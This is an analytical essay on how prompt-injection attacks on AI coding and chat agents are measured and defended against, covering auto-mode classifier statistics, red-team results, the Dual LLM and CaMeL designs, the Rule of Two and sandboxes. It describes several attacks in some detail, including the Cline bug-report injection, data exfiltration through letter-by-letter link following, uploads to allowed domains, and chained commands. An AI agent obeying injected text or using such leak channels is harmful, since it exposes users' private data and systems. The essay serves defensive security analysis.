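Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) sets out the evidence, including an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester worked through a coding session in which one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring.

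The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Human review added very little to auto mode, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands it allowed and the other 110 got past both.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a wrong click, so programmers guarding their own systems might do better. Still, the result counts against Willison's 2022 suggestion that a human could approve the dangerous steps. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous actions.

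Those commands tested whether auto mode recognises danger, not whether it resists an attacker trying to get around it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, came closer to testing resistance in a two-week exercise. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic some that worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved against attacks Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that Anthropic had done more than patch the known examples. Apollo did not develop new attacks against the strengthened version, so the 7% does not show how well the classifier would resist an attacker who did.

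### What 720 failed attacks can show

Anthropic's strongest claim about prompt injection comes from tests by Trajectory Labs, an outside firm it commissioned. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that could have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as stealing sensitive data or committing financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

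If all 720 attempts were independent, dividing three by the number of attempts, as for the emailed challenge, would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate. But the ten runs of each scenario use the same attack, and if they nearly always end the same way, the test effectively contains only 72 independent trials and the bound rises to about 4%. Even at a 0.4% success rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

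Neither bound applies to an attacker who adapts. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models it reported on. Nasr and colleagues had shown how much adapting an attack can matter. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, also contributed to Anthropic's article.

The same evaluation included agents with no reviewing model, and it covered Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose Auto-review mode also checks actions. These were the attack success rates:

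| Agent | Without automated review | With automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack on their own. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate amounts to two successful attacks in 2,160. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how well it stops injections.

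The Codex result is better evidence that a reviewing model helps. Auto-review cut successful attacks by about 70%, but roughly one attempt in seventeen still succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, so the current figure may differ.

### Willison on auto mode

When auto mode first appeared in March, Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by protections that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox, which uses ordinary code to restrict an agent's access to files and the network.

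By August, Anthropic's staff were making bolder claims. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, had told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and Wu's colleague Thariq Shihipar joked that they should have titled the August article "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wrote that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He was not sure how any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package if its documentation described a harmful step as a routine part of running the tests. The programmer wants the tests run, so the step appears to match the request.

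Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported bypassing auto mode. Willison added a correction accepting that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had not followed instructions planted by the attacker.

### Models trained to resist injection

The low success rate without auto mode suggests that Anthropic's models now provide most of the protection themselves. Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge suggests the same. About 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none of them extracted its secret. The assistant's prompt contained a short list of rules, including never to follow emailed instructions to reveal credentials or run commands. A similar warning had failed to protect GPT-3 from Riley Goodside's attack in 2022.

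The result surprised Willison, though he said it matched what he had been seeing. He conceded that training helps but still warned about systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.6 support that caution. VentureBeat, citing the system card in which Anthropic published the results, reports that all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment failed, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, so most persistent attacks succeeded even with safeguards. A good result in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same model.

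Newer models resist injection better on coding tasks. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, reports from the system card for Claude Fable 5 that adaptive injection attacks succeeded 0.41% of the time against that model and 2.09% of the time against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. This is stronger evidence than the 720 failed attempts because the attacks adapted. It also shows that adaptive attacks do not always succeed nearly 100% of the time, at least in coding and with the methods Anthropic tried.

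In his 2022 post, Willison mainly argued against using a second model to detect injection, which is different from training a model to resist it. The good results for trained models therefore do not refute that argument. They show that more AI training can greatly reduce the risk, but his black-box objection still applies.

### The disaster Willison predicted for 2026

Willison had predicted that 2026 would bring "a challenger disaster for coding agents security", referring to the space shuttle Challenger. He had discussed the comparison in December 2025 in connection with an essay by Rehberger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organisation ignores safety rules without consequences and comes to treat the risk as normal. Rehberger argued that AI companies were making this mistake by confusing "the absence of a successful attack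 with the presence of robust security".

In May 2026 Willison wrote that the disaster had still not happened. In August he said he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" by the end of the year, and none of his posts on prompt injection up to mid-September reported such an event. The lack of a disaster is some evidence that the defences work, but it could also mean that few capable attackers have tried.

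One attack earlier in the year came close. Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, used Claude Code to sort bug reports, which anyone could file in its public repository. The researcher Adnan Khan found that a prompt injection in a report's title could, after several more steps, expose the credentials Cline used to publish its software. He warned the company, but it did not act promptly, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version of Cline. Willison reported in March that this version installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on users' machines but did nothing worse. Cline had limited the sorting agent's access to important secrets, but the agent could run any command and shared a storage cache with the system that published new releases.

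## Designs that limit the damage of an undetected attack

Cline's developers had tried to keep important secrets away from an agent that strangers could hijack, although the shared cache undid the precaution. Developers who limit damage assume that some injections will take control of the model, and they use ordinary code to restrict what it can do next. A detector instead lowers the chance that an injection takes control.

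### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison proposed a design of this kind in April 2023. He wanted an assistant that could act on his email and files, but saw no way to stop it from obeying a stranger's message. He had also lost faith in human approval, because users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, divided the work among three components:

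- A privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. It never receives untrusted text.
- A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. It has no tools.
- A controller, which is ordinary code, runs the tools and stores the quarantined model's output in named variables. The privileged model sees only the names.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The assistant would work like this:

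1. The privileged model asks for the notes, and the controller fetches them and stores them as NOTES.
2. The privileged model asks for the document's name and Bob's address. The controller gives the notes to the quarantined model and stores its answers as DOCUMENT and ADDRESS.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the file named in DOCUMENT and email it to ADDRESS.
4. The controller replaces the names with the stored values and sends the email.

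If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, nothing gets forwarded, because only the model without tools reads it. Neither model has to judge whether the notes contain an attack, so Marco Buono's trick of dictating the detector's verdict doesn't work here.

Willison nevertheless called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that passes raw text to the privileged model removes its protection. A hijacked quarantined model could also write a message that persuades the user to paste disguised private data into a website. Willison, who was usually sceptical about detection, thought an AI-based warning might help there because unnecessary warnings do little harm.

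The Bob example shows another weakness, which Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out two years later. Somebody who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's email address. The controller still follows the plan, but sends the document to the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such agents, describes the same limit, that injected text cannot call a tool but can cause a wrong answer, which the plan then uses.

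### How CaMeL tracks where values came from

In March 2025, DeepMind researchers proposed a remedy called CaMeL. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from an untrusted value also counts as untrusted. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the tags against a policy.

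In the Bob example, the address comes from the notes, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted. If a policy allows email only to recipients the user already trusts, the attacker's address fails the check and the system asks the user. An attacker could instead leave the address alone and substitute the name of a confidential file. Using the tags for readers, a policy can refuse to send that file unless Bob is allowed to read it.

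But Bob's real address also comes from the notes, so if he is not yet a trusted contact, the user must approve the email. Most of Anthropic's testers failed at human approval. One unfamiliar address is probably easier to judge than a long series of commands, but only if such requests stay rare.

Narisetty and colleagues report the CaMeL paper's results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model. The defended agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within the researchers' threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

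DeepMind's researchers also demonstrated side channels, through which information leaks from a program's behaviour instead of its intended output. For example, a plan might send one of two prepared replies, depending on whether some private notes mention a merger. Neither reply contains text from the notes, but the recipient can tell from the reply whether they mention a merger. Tags that follow only the data miss this leak because it comes from the choice of reply. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* confirms that such tags are insufficient for some plans.

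Willison praised CaMeL as the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and liked that it did not add more AI to catch attacks. The CaMeL paper states that prompt injection is still not solved. Users have to write and maintain CaMeL's security policies, and may tire of approving exceptions.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that developers have tested CaMeL and similar systems mostly with fixed lists of attacks, the method that made detectors look strong. They ran a small adaptive test on Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of permissions. On an agent using a 7-billion-parameter model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time. They tried only one hand-written adaptive attack on a weak model, so a stronger search might do better. But the attacker's task is harder than evading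 a classifier, because the attack must cause harm using only actions that the policy permits.

### Six patterns and what they give up

By June 2025, researchers from IBM, Google, ETH Zurich and elsewhere had collected six designs of this kind in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the principle that after an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

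| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent cannot read something and respond to it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | An injection can change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate, restricted model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get itself selected, and richer answers are unsafe |
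| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only through named variables | An injection can corrupt a value that the plan uses |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives, as in CaMeL | An injection can still alter the text that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply cannot draw on details of the original request |

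All six designs restrict what the agent can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so they ask what narrower agents could do safely. For a programming agent, they suggest having a quarantined model convert untrusted documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This format leaves an attacker less room, but it still allows some free text, and Willison wondered in his series *Prompt injection* whether an inventive attacker could fit a harmful instruction even into a function name.

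### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

These patterns are for developers, but in June 2025 Willison published a simpler test that users could apply too. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, takes in text that strangers may have written, and can send information out. He called this combination the lethal trifecta. One connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, combined all three by letting an agent read bug reports from strangers, open private repositories and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

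Willison listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such thefts since April 2023. Vendors had fixed most of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But people who connect tools from several suppliers can recreate the combination themselves, and no single vendor can prevent that.

The trifecta covers only theft. An injection can also make an agent delete files or spend money, which requires no route out for data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published in October 2025, covers these cases as well. It allows an agent at most two of these properties in one session:

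- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property includes access to any sensitive system. An agent without it may write and communicate freely only where the results don't matter to the user's security, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

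Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but the rule then depends on someone correctly judging which systems are sensitive. Cline's developers might well have appeared to follow it, since few people would have listed a storage cache as a sensitive system. The one-session limit can also fail. Google's Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive warn in a paper on agent security, which Willison reviewed, that an injection saved in an agent's memory can influence later, unrelated sessions.

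Díaz, Kern and Olive also describe a way to limit the harm. Code could block any purchase over $500 and ask the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500. An injection could still waste money in small amounts, so the code would also need to limit total spending. Because code would enforce both limits, no injected text could raise them.

### Lockdown Mode and sandboxes

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT removes much of the trifecta's third element, the ability to communicate externally. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode also disables agent mode, deep research and file downloads.

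Willison approved of the setting because its restrictions are deterministic and no AI system decides when they apply. He also concluded that ChatGPT's defaults do not robustly protect against a determined data thief. OpenAI describes the setting as unnecessary for most users.

OpenAI warns on its help page *Lockdown Mode* that even with Lockdown Mode on, data could still escape through connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. A user can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it does not affect network access in Codex.

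The difficulty with the sandboxes that Willison prefers for coding agents is deciding which connections to allow. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could by default contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own. In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an injection could make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Johann Rehberger had found a similar gap in August 2025 in ChatGPT, whose list of safe image addresses included a cloud service where anyone could rent storage and read the access logs.

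Lists of safe commands have the same problem. Snowflake's Cortex agent could run certain commands without approval, and PromptArmor found that one of them could contain a second, harmful command. Snowflake has fixed the flaw. Willison says he doesn't trust such lists at all. He would rather assume that an agent will do anything its process is permitted to do, and set the limits outside the agent.

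In each case the attacker found something that the rule allowed but its writers had overlooked, so the attacker did not have to manipulate the filter into changing a decision.

### A gap in Claude's web-fetch rule

Willison argued in 2025 that a mistake in applying parameterized queries can be fixed completely. Claude's rule for fetching web pages is a good test of whether this is true of other deterministic controls. Claude's chat assistant can remember private facts about its user and open web pages, so an attacker might use an injection to make it add those facts to a web address and visit it. The site's owner would then find them in the site's logs. Anthropic defended against this by letting the fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned, so Claude could not open an address it had composed itself.

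Claude was also permitted to follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a website that offered a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Each link was permitted, but the sequence of visits revealed the name. Willison reported in July 2026 that Paul had obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and fixed it by stopping the tool from following links in fetched pages.

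Each choice among 26 links leaks one letter, so six choices can distinguish 26^6, or about 309 million, different strings. Removing the links closes this channel. If the code implements the new rule correctly, no rewording of Paul's page can reopen it, whereas retraining a detector cannot provide that guarantee.

That certainty covers only one route, and Claude may still have other ways to leak data. In principle, an attacker with eight pages in a set of search results could learn up to three bits from which one Claude opened, since 2^3 is 8. This would be a slow and awkward way to steal data, and an engineer can identify it by reading the rule. Willison's claim therefore holds for a known flaw in a deterministic control, but not for flaws that nobody has noticed. The repair also prevents Claude from following useful links on pages it has fetched.

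### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks completed from 84% to 77% overall, but the loss can be much larger on some kinds of task. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its agent's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They built an agent in a small programming language that labels every value and always enforces its rules. Their agent did about as well as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from CaMeL's design, though this comparison covers only one group of tasks.

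The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Normally such an agent looks, acts and looks again, so untrusted content can influence every decision. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance, with branches for whatever the screen might show. A quarantined model then reported what was on the screen. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo.

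The design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, but that figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading the screen, the success rate on the same tasks was 28%. Foerster and colleagues still showed that such agents can work with a plan fixed in advance, which had been assumed impossible, and they expect better planning models to narrow the performance gap.

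Foerster and colleagues also found an attack that a fixed plan does not stop. A plan might include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one and lead the agent to a malicious site while it follows a branch its own planner wrote. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the same click could close a notice or delete a file. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, but attacks got past both. They conclude that any defence against this problem in computer-use agents will be probabilistic, which means AI checks are still needed for work that ordinary code cannot yet do.

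An agent cannot fully plan some tasks in advance. If a programmer asks it to follow a new package's installation instructions, the untrusted text determines the steps. Microsoft's Fides instead plans one action at a time and hides tool outputs from the planner. In tests by Foerster and colleagues, the Fides version achieved similar results but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while the CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many. Planning one action at a time also leaves the original problem unsolved, because a planner that never sees the instructions cannot work out what they require.

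Policies and labels need maintenance too. Willison admitted that after two decades in application security he still had not fully mastered Amazon's cloud permission system, so he was nervous about asking ordinary users to manage something similar. A correct policy also fails if the labels are wrong. Narisetty and colleagues note that most systems treat whatever the user types as trusted, including text the user has unwittingly copied from an attacker. In Fides, a value that someone forgot to label counts as trusted by default.

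Access rules also cannot ensure that an answer is accurate. If a user asks for a summary of a contract, an injection in the contract can make the quarantined model omit a penalty clause. The assistant sends no data out and calls no forbidden tool, yet the user may sign because of the summary. OpenAI acknowledges that in Lockdown Mode, too, an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can produce an incorrect answer.
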